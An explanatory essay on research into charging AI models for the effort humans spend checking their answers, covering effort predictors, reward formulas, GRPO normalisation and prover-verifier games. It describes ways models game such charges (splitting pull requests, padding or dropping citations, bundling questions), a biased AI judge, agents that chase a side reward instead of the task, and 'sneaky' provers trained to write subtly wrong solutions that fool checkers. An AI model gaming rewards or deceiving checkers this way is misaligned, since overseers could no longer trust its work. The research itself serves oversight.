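Even without a charge for rater effort, AI models can produce shorter text that takes longer to read per word. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on eye-tracking data, which shows how long people look at each word. They used it to predict reading times for 496 human-written articles and for AI rewrites meant to keep the same information. The rewrites were shorter but used longer and rarer words. Their predicted total reading time was slightly lower, but their predicted time per word was higher, so a word count would overstate how much reading time they saved.

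A predictor like theirs would detect that trick, but it uses only the text of the answer. It can't distinguish a sentence based on an exact quotation from one based on nothing, so it would predict that a smoothly written fabrication takes little effort to check.

Citation counts reflect some of the rater's steps, but Worledge and colleagues found that the counts alone don't explain checking time. A model could lower the count by citing a whole book once instead of three exact pages.

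For code, developers could use the size of the change to predict review effort. Programmers usually propose changes as pull requests, which others review before merging. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied 33,707 pull requests written by AI agents. They defined effort as the number of reviews and comments a pull request received. They then trained a model to predict which pull requests would be in the top fifth, using only information available at submission, such as the number of lines added and the file types.

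They measured its success as the chance that it would rank a random high-effort pull request above a random other one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Information used | Tested on later pull requests | Tested on unfamiliar projects |
|---|---|---|
| Size alone | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Size, file types and other features | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Written description, read by a language model | – | 0.52 |

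Reviewers who looked only at the fifth of pull requests with the highest predicted effort would catch 69 percent of the high-effort ones. Size alone looked almost as good as the full model at predicting effort, but the full model held up better in tests on unfamiliar projects. It still missed some small pull requests that looked safe but stalled because the agent couldn't handle subjective feedback.

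A model could avoid a charge on size by splitting one change into five pull requests. Developers could add up the charges for the pieces, though a sensible split helps reviewers. The model could also write the same logic in fewer, denser lines, which would lower the charge but make the code harder to review. The other features have similar weaknesses. One was whether the description contained a phrase such as "plan:" or "steps:", which a model could add.

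This measure of effort also misses most of the work of a reviewer who reads for an hour and approves without comment, because reading leaves almost no record. Maintainers merged 28.3 percent of the pull requests within a minute, which is hardly long enough to read much code. A predictor trained on these records would learn that such changes take little effort to check, when perhaps nobody checked them.

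Developers could instead have a language model rate how easy an answer is to read. A rating can reflect things that counts miss, such as jargon or a muddled request, but a model in training may learn to write whatever that particular judge rates highly. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) compared the readability ratings of two AI judges with those of human annotators. One judge, made by OpenAI, agreed with the annotators 90 percent of the time, and the other about 71 percent. The OpenAI judge still slightly favored messages from OpenAI's models. When it compared those with messages from other companies' models, it disagreed with the annotators in 8 of 84 judgments, each time in favor of OpenAI's.

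The most direct method would be to train a model on timed human checks. Developers would time raters on a few thousand answers, some with planted errors, and estimate how long each kind of answer takes to check at the required accuracy. The model would then learn to predict that time from the question, the answer and its sources. Cekini and colleagues did this for reading and tested their model on texts and readers from a separate study, but none of these researchers did it for checking AI answers.

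This predictor would also learn the raters' mistakes, such as approving persuasive answers too quickly. Its predictions would probably get worse as training changed the answers, much as Dao and colleagues' predictions did on unfamiliar projects. To catch this, developers could keep timing people as they check a random sample of new answers, including some with planted errors, and retrain the predictor when its estimates drift from the measured times.

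### Charging an AI agent for its questions

Zhang and colleagues built a predicted cost of this kind for a neighboring problem. AI agents often ask users questions during a task, such as which size they want when exchanging an order. Counting the questions treats a useful one and a pointless one alike. The researchers instead charged one unit per question plus two surcharges:

cost of a question = 1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

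An AI judge gives each question a score r, from 0 to 20, for how easy it is to understand and answer, and a score v, from 0 to 10, for how worthwhile it is to ask. A question gets a high v only if the task depends on the answer, the user can supply it and hasn't already done so, and the agent can't look it up. The surcharge for a low v is called avoidability. A question with an r of 16 and a v of 8 costs 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units, and the worst possible question costs 3.

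Each session's score was R − λA, where R is the reward for the task and A is the total cost of the questions. The charge for checking has the same form.

To see whether the formula matched people's sense of effort, the researchers had two annotators compare 60 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair had the same number of questions, but their costs differed by at least half a unit. When the annotators had a preference, they picked the higher-cost conversation as more tiring 75 percent of the time.

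Nearly all of that came from avoidability, which alone matched the annotators' choices 73.6 percent of the time. Reading effort alone and the number of words in the questions each matched about 57 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If checking works the same way, a charge should focus more on avoidable steps, such as hunting for a page number, than on dense prose.

The researchers then limited how many questions agents could ask. They tested eight models on four kinds of customer-service task:

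| Most questions allowed | Cut in cost | Reward lost (points out of 100) | Share of the benefit of asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| Two | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| Three | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

The agents kept 86 to 94 percent of the reward they had earned without a limit. But they could earn much of that reward without asking anything, so the last column better shows how much reward is lost because of the limits. On average, the questions that a limit of three removed had earned about 1.8 points of reward per unit of effort, so a user who would give up more than 1.8 points to avoid a unit of effort is better off with the limit.

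The limit applied to messages, and one message could contain several questions. The share of messages that contained more than one question rose from 52.5 percent without a limit to 64.1 percent with a limit of one message, although nobody had trained the agents to get around the limit. Training a model under such a limit would give it a stronger incentive to bundle its questions.

The savings also depended on what the researchers counted. They exempted requests that the company's rules required, such as asking for proof of identity. Charging one unit for each of these requests would reduce the one-question limit's saving from 73 to 37.7 percent.

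This study measured the burden that questions place on users, not the burden of checking answers. It evaluated existing models without training them, and AI models played the users. The units of burden came from ratings and from weights the researchers chose in advance, so they can't be converted into minutes. The results also varied by task. When agents had to track down obscure facts, limits of one to eight questions cut the burden by only 15.6 percent on average and lowered the reward by 3.1 points.

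### Who does the checking when AI writes the code

An agent can produce a pull request in minutes, but someone else has to review it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries, and 77.8 percent reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. The paper also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code.

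If the person submitting code hasn't explained its purpose, tested it properly or agreed to maintain it, the reviewer has to make up for that. This extra work has been called "reviewability debt". Charging for the effort of checking would count it against the model that wrote the code.

Reviewers also check AI-written code differently. In a companion paper on the same survey, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 61.1 percent of respondents said they require more evidence for it. For AI-written code, 55.2 percent counted reasoning through the critical cases themselves as sufficient evidence, compared with 28.5 percent for human-written code. They also emphasized inspecting the tests, running the code themselves and checking that it fits the rest of the project more than they did for human-written code. Some rewrite part of the logic to check it. Fifty lines from an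 AI may therefore take more steps to check than fifty lines from a colleague, and a charge based on size would not reflect the difference. *Plausible Is Not Enough* proposes evaluating coding agents partly by how much checking they leave to reviewers.

These are self-reports, and the survey may have exaggerated some differences. For instance, it asked about changes meant to reorganize code without altering what it does. If the automatic tests passed, 52.3 percent of respondents said they would probably accept such a change from a person without further explanation, but only 19.7 percent said so for a change from an AI. The question about AI always came second and referred to additional human explanation, so the researchers treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of AI authorship.

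Asked what makes them postpone or skip an AI-written pull request, 64.9 percent of reviewers surveyed chose a vague or generic description, and 51 percent chose a very large change that the author hadn't broken into clear parts. This may be one reason descriptions predicted effort so poorly for Dao and colleagues. If a vague description puts reviewers off, the pull request gets few comments and looks easy to check. Developers who train a predictor on review records would need to separate changes that reviewers approved quickly from those they avoided.

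## Putting the charge into the training reward

Once developers have estimated the effort needed to check an answer, from timed checks or a prediction, they must decide how that estimate should affect the reward. Some training rewards already score a model's citations, so they are a natural place to add a charge.

### What current citation rewards leave out

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to search the web and write long reports with citations. Part of its reward depended on those citations. A second AI model judged each claim on two points. Recall was how well the cited text supported the claim, with 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Precision was 1 if the cited text was relevant and 0 if it wasn't. The harmonic mean of the two, called F1, was the claim's score, and the whole report earned

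citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × share of valid citations

A citation was valid if it pointed to something the model had retrieved. An uncited claim scored 0 if the judge decided it needed a citation, and 1 if the judge decided it didn't, as with transitions.

Suppose a report makes ten claims and all its citations are valid. Eight claims have full support, one has partial support and so an F1 of 0.67, and one needs a citation but has none. The average score per claim is 0.87 and the citation reward is 0.92. The reward would be the same if every citation led to a whole web page instead of one passage, as long as the judge found the same support there. Shao and colleagues say that citations should ideally be as specific as possible, but a model earns no extra reward for specific citations.

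Another part of the training may even have favored reports that take longer to check. Shao and colleagues had an AI model write new scoring criteria during training, including penalties for bad habits. One habit they mention is copying retrieved text word for word to raise precision. Penalizing it probably makes reports better to read, but people in the study by Worledge and colleagues checked exact quotations faster than paraphrases.

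Shao and colleagues turned the citation reward off after 650 of the 4,000 training steps, because it had stopped improving and the judge's work was slowing the training down. They turned it back on for the last 650 steps because the citations had got worse. A charge for the effort of checking might also have to stay on for most of a training run.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, adapted this citation reward for a similar model and made it a fifth of the total. They added a small bonus for the number of different valid citations, up to six, which is worth at most 0.0027 of total reward per citation. Neither team subtracted anything for the time a person needs to check the report. Adding a charge to the total that Zhu and colleagues used would give

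reward = 0.5 × content + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × searches − λ × checking cost

The charge could be based on measured checking time, predicted checking time, or a stand-in such as a small verifier's error rate. With λ at 0.01 per minute, the charge for a citation that takes more than 16 seconds to check would exceed the bonus for including it. Padding a report with citations would no longer raise the reward, but citing a source for a claim that needs one still could.

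### Five forms of the charge

Subtraction is only one way to charge for checking. Suppose a model can answer a question in two ways, both correct. A synthesis of several sources has a value of 0.90 and takes six minutes to check. An answer made of quotations has a value of 0.75 and takes two minutes. (These numbers are invented, like those in the other worked examples below.) Which answer the model should give depends on the form of the charge:

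| Form of charge | Synthesis | Quoted answer | Which does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction, λ = 0.02 per minute | 0.78 | 0.71 | Synthesis |
| Subtraction, λ = 0.05 per minute | 0.60 | 0.65 | Quoted answer |
| Value per minute | 0.15 | 0.375 | Quoted answer |
| Hard limit of five minutes | 0 | 0.75 | Quoted answer |
| Charge on correct answers only, λ = 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.71 | Synthesis |
| Budget averaging four minutes per answer | – | – | Half of each |

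With subtraction, the synthesis and the quoted answer tie when λ is 0.0375, because the synthesis is worth 0.15 more but takes four minutes longer to verify (0.15 ÷ 4 = 0.0375). The synthesis wins only when λ is lower than that.

Dividing an answer's value by the minutes needed to check it avoids choosing a charge per minute, but it favors answers that are quick to check and not very good. An answer worth 0.40 that takes one minute to check would score 0.40 and beat both of the others. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) describes a similar measure for a model's reasoning, which divides the square of accuracy by length. Squaring value in the same way gives quality more weight. The poor answer would then score 0.16, behind the quoted answer at 0.28, but it would win again if a rater could check it in 30 seconds.

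A hard limit gives no reward to any answer that takes too long to check. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) used similar limits on length in *Learning When to Think*, where they trained a small model to choose how long to reason about each mathematics problem. If the model chose brief reasoning but its answer came after 3,000 tokens (pieces of words), they counted the answer as wrong even if it was correct. A limit on checking time would make rater hours easy to plan. But a five-minute limit would not distinguish a one-minute check from a five-minute one, or a six-minute check from one that takes a week. Zhu and Li also describe a softer limit on length, under which the score falls steadily the further an answer exceeds the limit.

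Charging only correct answers is meant to stop a model from giving up accuracy for speed, but developers also have to cap the charge at less than the difference in value between a correct answer and a wrong one. Suppose a correct answer has a value of 1, a wrong one has a value of 0, and the charge λ is 0.0375 per minute of checking. If the full charge is subtracted from every answer's value, a correct answer that takes 30 minutes to check earns −0.125, while a wrong answer that a rater can reject in one minute earns about −0.04. Exempting wrong answers from the charge would raise the wrong answer's reward to 0 and widen the gap.

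Kassenaar and colleagues solved the same problem for length by multiplying instead of subtracting. The reward for a correct answer in the brief mode started at 1.20 and fell by a small percentage with each token, reaching 1.00 at 3,000 tokens. A wrong answer scored 0, so it could never beat a correct one. The model's answers became 41 percent shorter on average, and its accuracy on held-out problems fell from 79.6 to 78.2 percent. The experiment also used hard limits and a choice of modes, and it measured length rather than time spent checking, so it gives little evidence of how much a charge for checking would reduce accuracy.

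*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) explains why a larger weight on accuracy may not be enough. When one goal is much easier than another, a model often concentrates on the easy one regardless of the weights. Liu and colleagues got better results on the goal they cared about most by giving the easier reward only when the harder one reached a set level. Making an answer quick to check may often be easier than making it correct, so the same approach could help here.

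This form would give the model no reason to reduce the time raters spend on wrong answers. It also requires developers to know which answers are correct. If they rely on raters' verdicts, a persuasive wrong answer is rewarded as if it were correct, minus the charge.

### What a minute of a rater's time is worth

A budget constraint limits the average checking time rather than the time for each answer, and gives developers a way to set λ. Suppose a model must answer 100 questions and raters must check every answer. Quoted answers to all 100 would take 200 minutes to check and have a total value of 75. Syntheses would take 600 minutes and have a total value of 90. If the raters have 400 minutes, the model does best by giving 50 of each, for a total value of 82.5.

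One more minute of rater time would pay for a quarter of the switch from a quoted answer to a synthesis. That switch adds 0.15, so the minute is worth 0.0375. This is the λ at which the two answers tie, and with a different budget it would change:

| Rater time for 100 questions | Best use of it | Value of one more minute (λ) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 200 minutes | Quoted answers to as many questions as possible | 0.375 |
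| 200 to 600 minutes | A mixture of quoted answers and syntheses | 0.0375 |
| More than 600 minutes | Syntheses for every question | 0 |

The first row assumes that an unanswered question is worth nothing, and its λ equals the quoted answer's value per minute. Dividing value by minutes therefore makes sense when raters have more questions than they could ever get through, but not when they have time to check an answer to every question.

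The main advantage of a budget over a hard limit is that it allows for differences between real questions. A synthesis may add 0.40 to the value of one answer and 0.02 to another. With one λ for all questions, the model gains by writing a synthesis where it adds the most value, and the budget allows a few long checks if the others are short.

Developers can start with a guess for λ, then raise it when the average check takes longer than the budget allows and lower it when there is time to spare. The λ they end up with may be far from 0.0375, because the result of training also depends on how the model answered beforehand. In the ideal solution that Shapira and colleagues describe, two answers with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to each other. If the model wrote nine syntheses for every quoted answer before training, it would still do so at λ = 0.0375, and checks would average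 5.6 minutes instead of four. If training pushes as hard as in the example of the confident footnotes (β = 3), λ would have to be about 0.22 for the model to write equal numbers of each.

The budget should reflect the time that developers want to save. If they want to make answers easier for users to check, it should reflect how long users will spend checking, which may be much less time than a paid rater would spend.

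### When a rater can make only one check

A hard limit can apply to the number of checks instead of the time. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) works out how well a listener can do with a single check. In the paper's model, a speaker knows two facts and wants the listener to accept a request regardless of the facts. The listener wants to accept only if the facts justify it, but can check just one. For example, an employer may want to hire a worker only if the worker did well on average in two earlier jobs, but have time to interview only one former employer.

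Suppose a worker's score in each of two jobs is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the employer should hire if the scores add up to at least 1. If the employer ignores what the worker says and always checks the first job, the best rule is to hire when that score is at least 1/2, which gives the wrong decision a quarter of the time. The employer does better by letting the worker choose which job to check and hiring if that score is at least 2/3. This rule is wrong one time in six, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule with a single check can do better.

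A model rewarded when a rater accepts its answer is in much the same position as the worker. A rater with time for one check might therefore let the model choose its strongest piece of evidence, but hold it to a higher standard than one the rater had chosen.

For some claims, a random check works better. Suppose a lawyer argues that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge has time to investigate only one. The judge can't tell from one testimony alone whether the two conflict, but can ask the lawyer what both witnesses said, check one at random, and accept the argument if the lawyer described that testimony correctly. If each testimony can take ten equally likely forms, the judge will be wrong 5 percent of the time, compared with at least 9 percent under any non-random rule. An AI answer that compares two studies is similar, because a model that can predict which study the rater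 will open only has to describe that one correctly.

Even the best rule leaves some errors. If a listener accepts a true account after confirming one fact, a speaker with only that fact right can give the same account and be accepted too. Glazer and Rubinstein consider an honest speaker with a good case and two others who could each copy the honest account and get one fact right. They show that under any rule, the chances of a wrong decision about each of the three speakers add up to at least 1. The best rule never errs more than a third of the time overall, but developers may need much greater accuracy, in which case raters have to make more checks.

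In this model the speaker has nothing to lose by lying, because the worst outcome is a rejection. In training, developers can make being caught worse than a rejection by adding a penalty. Suppose acceptance is worth 1, admitting a weak case is worth 0, and a random check exposes a half-true account half the time. Any penalty larger than 1 makes the half-true account worth less on average than the admission. This only discourages falsehoods the AI can recognize, not honest mistakes.

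### Charging for missing support

So far both answers have come with sources. Now suppose the model can also give an uncited answer with a value of 0.85. A rater can read it in half a minute, but checking it from scratch, which includes finding the evidence, takes 15 minutes. With λ at 0.0375, everything depends on which of these times the developers charge for:

| Answer | Value | Minutes charged | Reward |
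|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | 0.90 | 6 | 0.675 |
| Quoted answer | 0.75 | 2 | 0.675 |
| Uncited answer, charged for reading | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.831 |
| Uncited answer, charged for a full check | 0.85 | 15 | 0.288 |

The uncited answer earns a higher reward if developers charge for less than about 4.7 minutes. If they charge for only half a minute, its reward is much higher, and training teaches the model to leave out its sources.

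Raising λ would make this worse. If developers charge the uncited answer only for reading time, it beats the quoted answer at every λ and beats the synthesis once λ is above about 0.009. If they charge it for the full 15 minutes, it loses to the synthesis at every λ and to the quoted answer once λ is above about 0.008. Developers therefore have to charge an unsupported claim for all the time a rater would need to check it.

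Developers could measure the effort needed to verify unsupported claims by removing the support from a sample of answers and timing how long raters take to reach the same accuracy without it. Charging for this effort also works for common knowledge. Nobody needs a source for the capital of France, and the charge for leaving one out would be tiny because raters can confirm the answer in seconds.

Existing rewards penalize missing citations, but the penalty doesn't depend on how long the rater needs to check the claim. Under the reward that Zhu and colleagues used, one missing citation in a report with ten claims lowers the total by 0.012, whether the claim takes a minute to check or a day. At λ = 0.0375, that equals the charge for 19 seconds of the rater's time.

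The penalty also shrinks as reports get longer, because the F1 score is an average. In a report with 40 claims, a missing citation lowers the score by only 0.003, though it makes just as much work for the rater. A model can also raise its average by adding transitions, which score 1 because they need no citation. Extra text wouldn't dilute a charge for the rater's 15 minutes, because checking time adds up across claims.

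A full charge for missing support creates an incentive of its own, since the model can also avoid it by leaving the claim out.

### When several answers to one prompt compete

The reward an answer receives isn't always what the model learns from. Both Shao and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues trained their models with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, eight in both projects, and training compares them with one another. In the standard version, each answer gets

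advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

where the standard deviation measures how spread out the group's rewards are. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, and a larger advantage has a stronger effect.

Subtracting the average cancels any checking time that all the answers share, so the model is not penalized for a question that is hard to check. But if all eight answers link to whole reports and take equally long to check, the entire charge cancels and the model learns nothing from it. Developers may first have to show the model some examples with better support, so that its answers vary.

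Dividing by the standard deviation causes a less obvious problem. Suppose a model writes four answers, all correct and all with a value of 1, which take 2, 3, 4 and 5 minutes to check:

| Minutes to check | Reward at λ = 0.01 | Reward at λ = 0.0001 | Advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.9998 | +1.34 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.9997 | +0.45 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.9996 | −0.45 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.9995 | −1.34 |

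Making λ a hundred times smaller shrinks the differences between the rewards and their standard deviation by the same factor, so the advantages stay the same. Some software calculates the standard deviation slightly differently, which gives advantages from +1.16 to −1.16, but these don't depend on λ either. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) derive the same independence from scale for a small bonus they added to a model's reward. Their software, like many other programs, adds a millionth to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. In the example above, this would make a noticeable difference only if λ fell to about a millionth.

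The size of λ does matter when a group contains both correct and wrong answers. Suppose the five-minute answer is wrong and has a value of 0. With λ at 0.01, the correct two-minute and four-minute answers get advantages of 0.60 and 0.55, while the wrong one gets −1.73. Saving two minutes now adds 0.05 to the advantage, about a fortieth of the 1.79 it added when all four answers were correct.

As a model improves, it produces more groups in which every answer is correct. The pressure to make answers quick to check therefore grows during training, even if λ stays fixed. Kassenaar and colleagues describe this problem for length penalties, where it diverts training from harder problems toward small reductions in length.

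The effect is even stronger with only two answers per prompt. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that the division then leaves only the sign of the difference between the rewards. In the example of the leaking water pipes, the quotation earned 0.79 and the link to a long report earned 0.68, but the model would have learned exactly as much if the link had earned 0.789.

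*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how badly this can go. Wang trained AI agents to do household tasks in a text-based simulation. The agents earned a large reward for completing the task and a small one for improving their predictions of what they would see next. When every attempt in a group failed, their rewards differed mainly in the small reward, and the division magnified that difference. Wang tried three sizes of the small reward, the largest ten times the smallest. In all three cases, the trained agents completed 1 percent of their tasks or none. In similar runs, agents had learned to make their surroundings predictable instead of doing the tasks. When Wang kept the small reward but removed the division, the agents did about as well as agents trained without the small reward.

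The arithmetic is the same for predicting observations and for making answers easy to check, though the goals differ. If every answer to a hard question is wrong, subtracting the charge from every answer's reward pushes the model toward whichever wrong answer a rater can check fastest. Applying the charge only to correct answers prevents this, but it doesn't help when all the answers are correct.

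The division also magnifies timing errors. If four answers take equally long to check but the recorded times differ by a few seconds, training treats those seconds as if they were a large difference. Checking times will often be noisy and close together, and *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved results when rewards were like that.

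Magnifying small differences can sometimes help. The model normally learns nothing from a group of answers that all earn the same reward, and a small bonus or charge gives it something to learn from. Gwak and Ritter rewarded certain patterns in a model's reasoning among answers that agreed with the majority, and its average accuracy on four benchmarks rose by about two percentage points more than with the standard reward. But developers who choose λ to reflect the value of a rater's minute need it to keep that meaning.

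### Keeping λ meaningful

The simplest remedy is to skip the division and use only the difference from the group average, a variant known as Dr. GRPO. In the group of four correct answers, the advantages would run from +0.015 to −0.015 with λ at 0.01, and would be a hundred times smaller with λ at 0.0001. Kassenaar and colleagues made this change for the same reason.

Leaving out the division also changes how much the model learns from different prompts. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), training on right-or-wrong rewards without the division gives easy and hard prompts equal weight in raising accuracy, while the standard version does not. A small charge may also become too weak to have much effect. Liu and colleagues left out the division when training a model to use software tools. The model learned to make correct requests as well as it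 did with their own method (described below), but it failed to learn the required format.

Another remedy is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, meaning all the answers to all the prompts in one training step. *TRiMS* (2026) describes this method for a model learning to reason more briefly. In a batch with plenty of right and wrong answers, the standard deviation might be 0.4. The answer that takes two minutes would then get an advantage of 0.04 with λ at 0.01, and 0.004 with λ at 0.001. The method works less well as the model improves. If nearly every answer in the batch is correct, most of the remaining spread comes from the charges for checking, and λ starts to cancel out again.

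Liu and colleagues propose scaling each reward separately within the group before combining them. Developers would calculate one advantage for value and another for the charge, multiply each by a weight and add them together. A final scaling across the batch keeps the totals in a stable range. This method worked better than standard GRPO in Liu and colleagues' experiments on tool use, mathematics and programming. It lets developers control how strongly the charge counts, because the weight no longer cancels within a group.

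But that weight doesn't set a fixed charge per minute, because scaling the charges separately gives checks of 2, 3, 4 and 5 seconds the same advantages as checks of 2, 3, 4 and 5 minutes. Training would therefore sacrifice as much quality to save a rater three seconds as to save three minutes. This method suits developers who want answers to be generally easier to check but don't need to set an exact trade-off between quality and time.

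If λ is meant to be the value of a rater's minute, developers should leave out the division within groups. They should also continue to measure how long raters take to check a sample of new answers. If checking times aren't falling, the charge may be too small relative to the other rewards. If checking times and accuracy are both falling, either λ is too high or the model has found a way to lower its charge without making its answers easier to check.

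## What happened when models were trained to be easy to check

As of December 2026, no published training run appears to have charged a model for the time raters spent checking its answers, though some researchers have used raters' times to learn what the raters preferred. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) treated a quick choice between two answers as a sign of a strong preference, so a fast choice widened the gap between the two answers' scores. A charge would instead reward whichever answer was quicker to check.

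One study trained reward models on response times from MultiPref, a collection of judgments from 227 crowdworkers, and compared each person's times only with that person's other times. The models performed poorly. The researchers suspect that the times included too much other work, because the crowdworkers also had to say how strong each preference was and justify it. Developers who want to charge outputs for checking effort may therefore learn little from the times their rating software already records. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) also uses response times to learn preferences from fewer comparisons, not to charge for effort.

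The reward in *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) looks more like the formula for the charge. Small language models had to submit a set of items sufficient for an answer, and they padded the set under an early version of the reward. A later version gave much more credit for exactly the right set and subtracted 0.05 for each surplus item and 0.005 for each probe the model made. If two items were enough and a model submitted four, it would score about 0.73 out of 1 under the early version and about 0.33 under the later one, ignoring probes. The later version therefore penalizes padding heavily, but it counts items and probes rather than anyone's time. In *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026), checking cost only determines which verifier judges each answer, so the answering model has no incentive to become easier to check.

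The most informative experiments on charging for rater effort replace the rater with software. Most reward a model when another model can check or follow its work.

### A small verifier in place of a rater

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family (the prover) to solve grade-school math problems in a way that a much smaller model (the verifier) could check. They hoped this would also make the solutions legible to people, meaning that people could tell whether the solutions were correct.

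For a prover's work to count as checkable, two things must be true:

- **Completeness:** the prover solves every problem correctly, and the verifier accepts every solution.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write.

Completeness alone isn't enough, because a verifier that accepts everything would satisfy it whenever the prover was right. Soundness serves the same purpose as the accuracy clause in the definition of checking cost. Real models can't meet either condition perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues measured how often the prover was right, how often the verifier accepted correct solutions, and how hard it was to make the verifier accept incorrect ones.

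*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) introduced the method and tested it on simple yes-or-no tasks. If a prover and verifier only cooperate, the verifier may learn to recognize a quirk in the prover's messages that happens to accompany true claims. It then looks accurate without checking anything. To test for this, the researchers froze each verifier and trained the prover further to fool it. A verifier trained against an adversary kept perfect precision, meaning that it accepted no false claims, while one trained with a cooperative prover had zero precision.

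*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that researchers have since used these games mainly to train models, rather than to help people review answers from a finished model.

### Training helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues trained the two models in alternating phases. They first trained the verifier to score correct solutions higher than wrong solutions to the same problem. Then they held the verifier fixed and trained the prover by reinforcement learning. For each problem, they randomly assigned the prover a helpful or a sneaky role. The prover earned a reward for solutions that the verifier scored highly, as long as they were correct in the helpful role or wrong in the sneaky role.

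The next verifier trained on a mixture that included these new solutions, so a trick that had fooled the last verifier was less likely to work again. Both models restarted from their original state in each round, and only the verifier's training examples changed. The two models trained on separate sets of problems.

The reward started from the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the batch, written V′:

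- if V′ is above zero and the solution suits the role, the reward is V′
- if V′ is above zero and the solution doesn't suit the role, the reward is −V′
- if V′ is zero or below, the reward is −1

Four solutions with invented scores show how this works:

| Solution | V′ | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | +0.8 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Correct but unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
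| Wrong but fairly convincing | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −0.6 | −1 | −1 |

A model in the helpful role gets a lower reward for a correct solution that the verifier scores low than for a wrong one that it scores fairly high. This reward therefore puts being convincing ahead of being correct, whereas a charge applied only to correct answers does the opposite.

The researchers also tried the opposite order, in which a solution earned the verifier's score if it suited the role and a fixed −2 if it didn't. This worked less well. The helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed different styles, and a very small classifier could tell them apart throughout training. Kirchner and colleagues think the verifier learned to recognize the style instead of checking the mathematics. They may not have found the best settings for this version, and they didn't test it on people, so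 it isn't strong evidence against rewarding correctness first. But it shows that a verifier can learn from the wrong clues when wrong examples look different from correct ones. A model that predicts checking time could have the same problem if developers plant easily recognized errors in its training examples.

None of these rewards includes a charge for the rater's time or effort. They use the verifier's score instead, and the researchers measured the effect on people only after training.

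### What people could check in 45 seconds

For the main human study, Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgments from 75 contractors. Each contractor saw a problem with a proposed solution and had 45 seconds to decide whether the whole solution was valid, without a calculator or scratch paper. Anyone about to run out of time had to guess. Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, worked for at most four hours and never learned which verdicts were right. The researchers excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

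OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) first tested a prover trained only to get the right answer. The prover's solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. Contractors took longer to judge these solutions and made more mistakes, nearly twice as many according to OpenAI's summary of the work. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the prover often got wrong, where a rater's check matters most.

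Training against the small verifier had the opposite effect. Over successive rounds, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. Improvement in both is better evidence than a fall in time alone, because contractors could also get faster by approving solutions carelessly.

However, the solutions became easier to check only relative to the earlier rounds. By the end, the game had made the helpful prover much better at solving problems than the model was before any of this training, but contractors could judge the solutions of both about equally well. The original model had learned from mathematics written by people, so its solutions were already easy to follow.

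The times are also less informative than the accuracy figures because the 45-second limit cuts off the longest checks and the reported times cover only solutions that contractors judged correctly.

In one of OpenAI's example problems, Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The original model wrote two short lines of arithmetic and answered 45. After five rounds of training, the prover worked out each person's age in turn and stated which fact in the problem it was using. Readers no longer had to work out where each number came from, but the solution was longer, so a penalty on length would have discouraged this change.

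Grade-school problems are a favorable test because they have standard solutions and known answers, which the researchers needed to train both models. An expert who checks a legal argument must also judge whether the sources are relevant and complete, and nobody has tested whether a small verifier can replace the expert in that kind of work.

### The pilot with sneaky solutions

Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether the sneaky solutions that fooled the verifier would fool people. In an earlier pilot, they gave ten contractors one minute to check each solution. The contractors caught fewer of the errors in solutions from later rounds.

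The errors had become less obvious. In the problem about Shawna's father, an early sneaky solution multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36, which a reader could spot at once. A later one gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 15 × 5 = 75. The arithmetic is right, but Shawna should be three times Aliya's age, not five. A reader has to compare the solution with the problem to find that error. When GPT-4 rated small portions of the sneaky solutions, the average portion improved over the rounds, but the worst one stayed poor.

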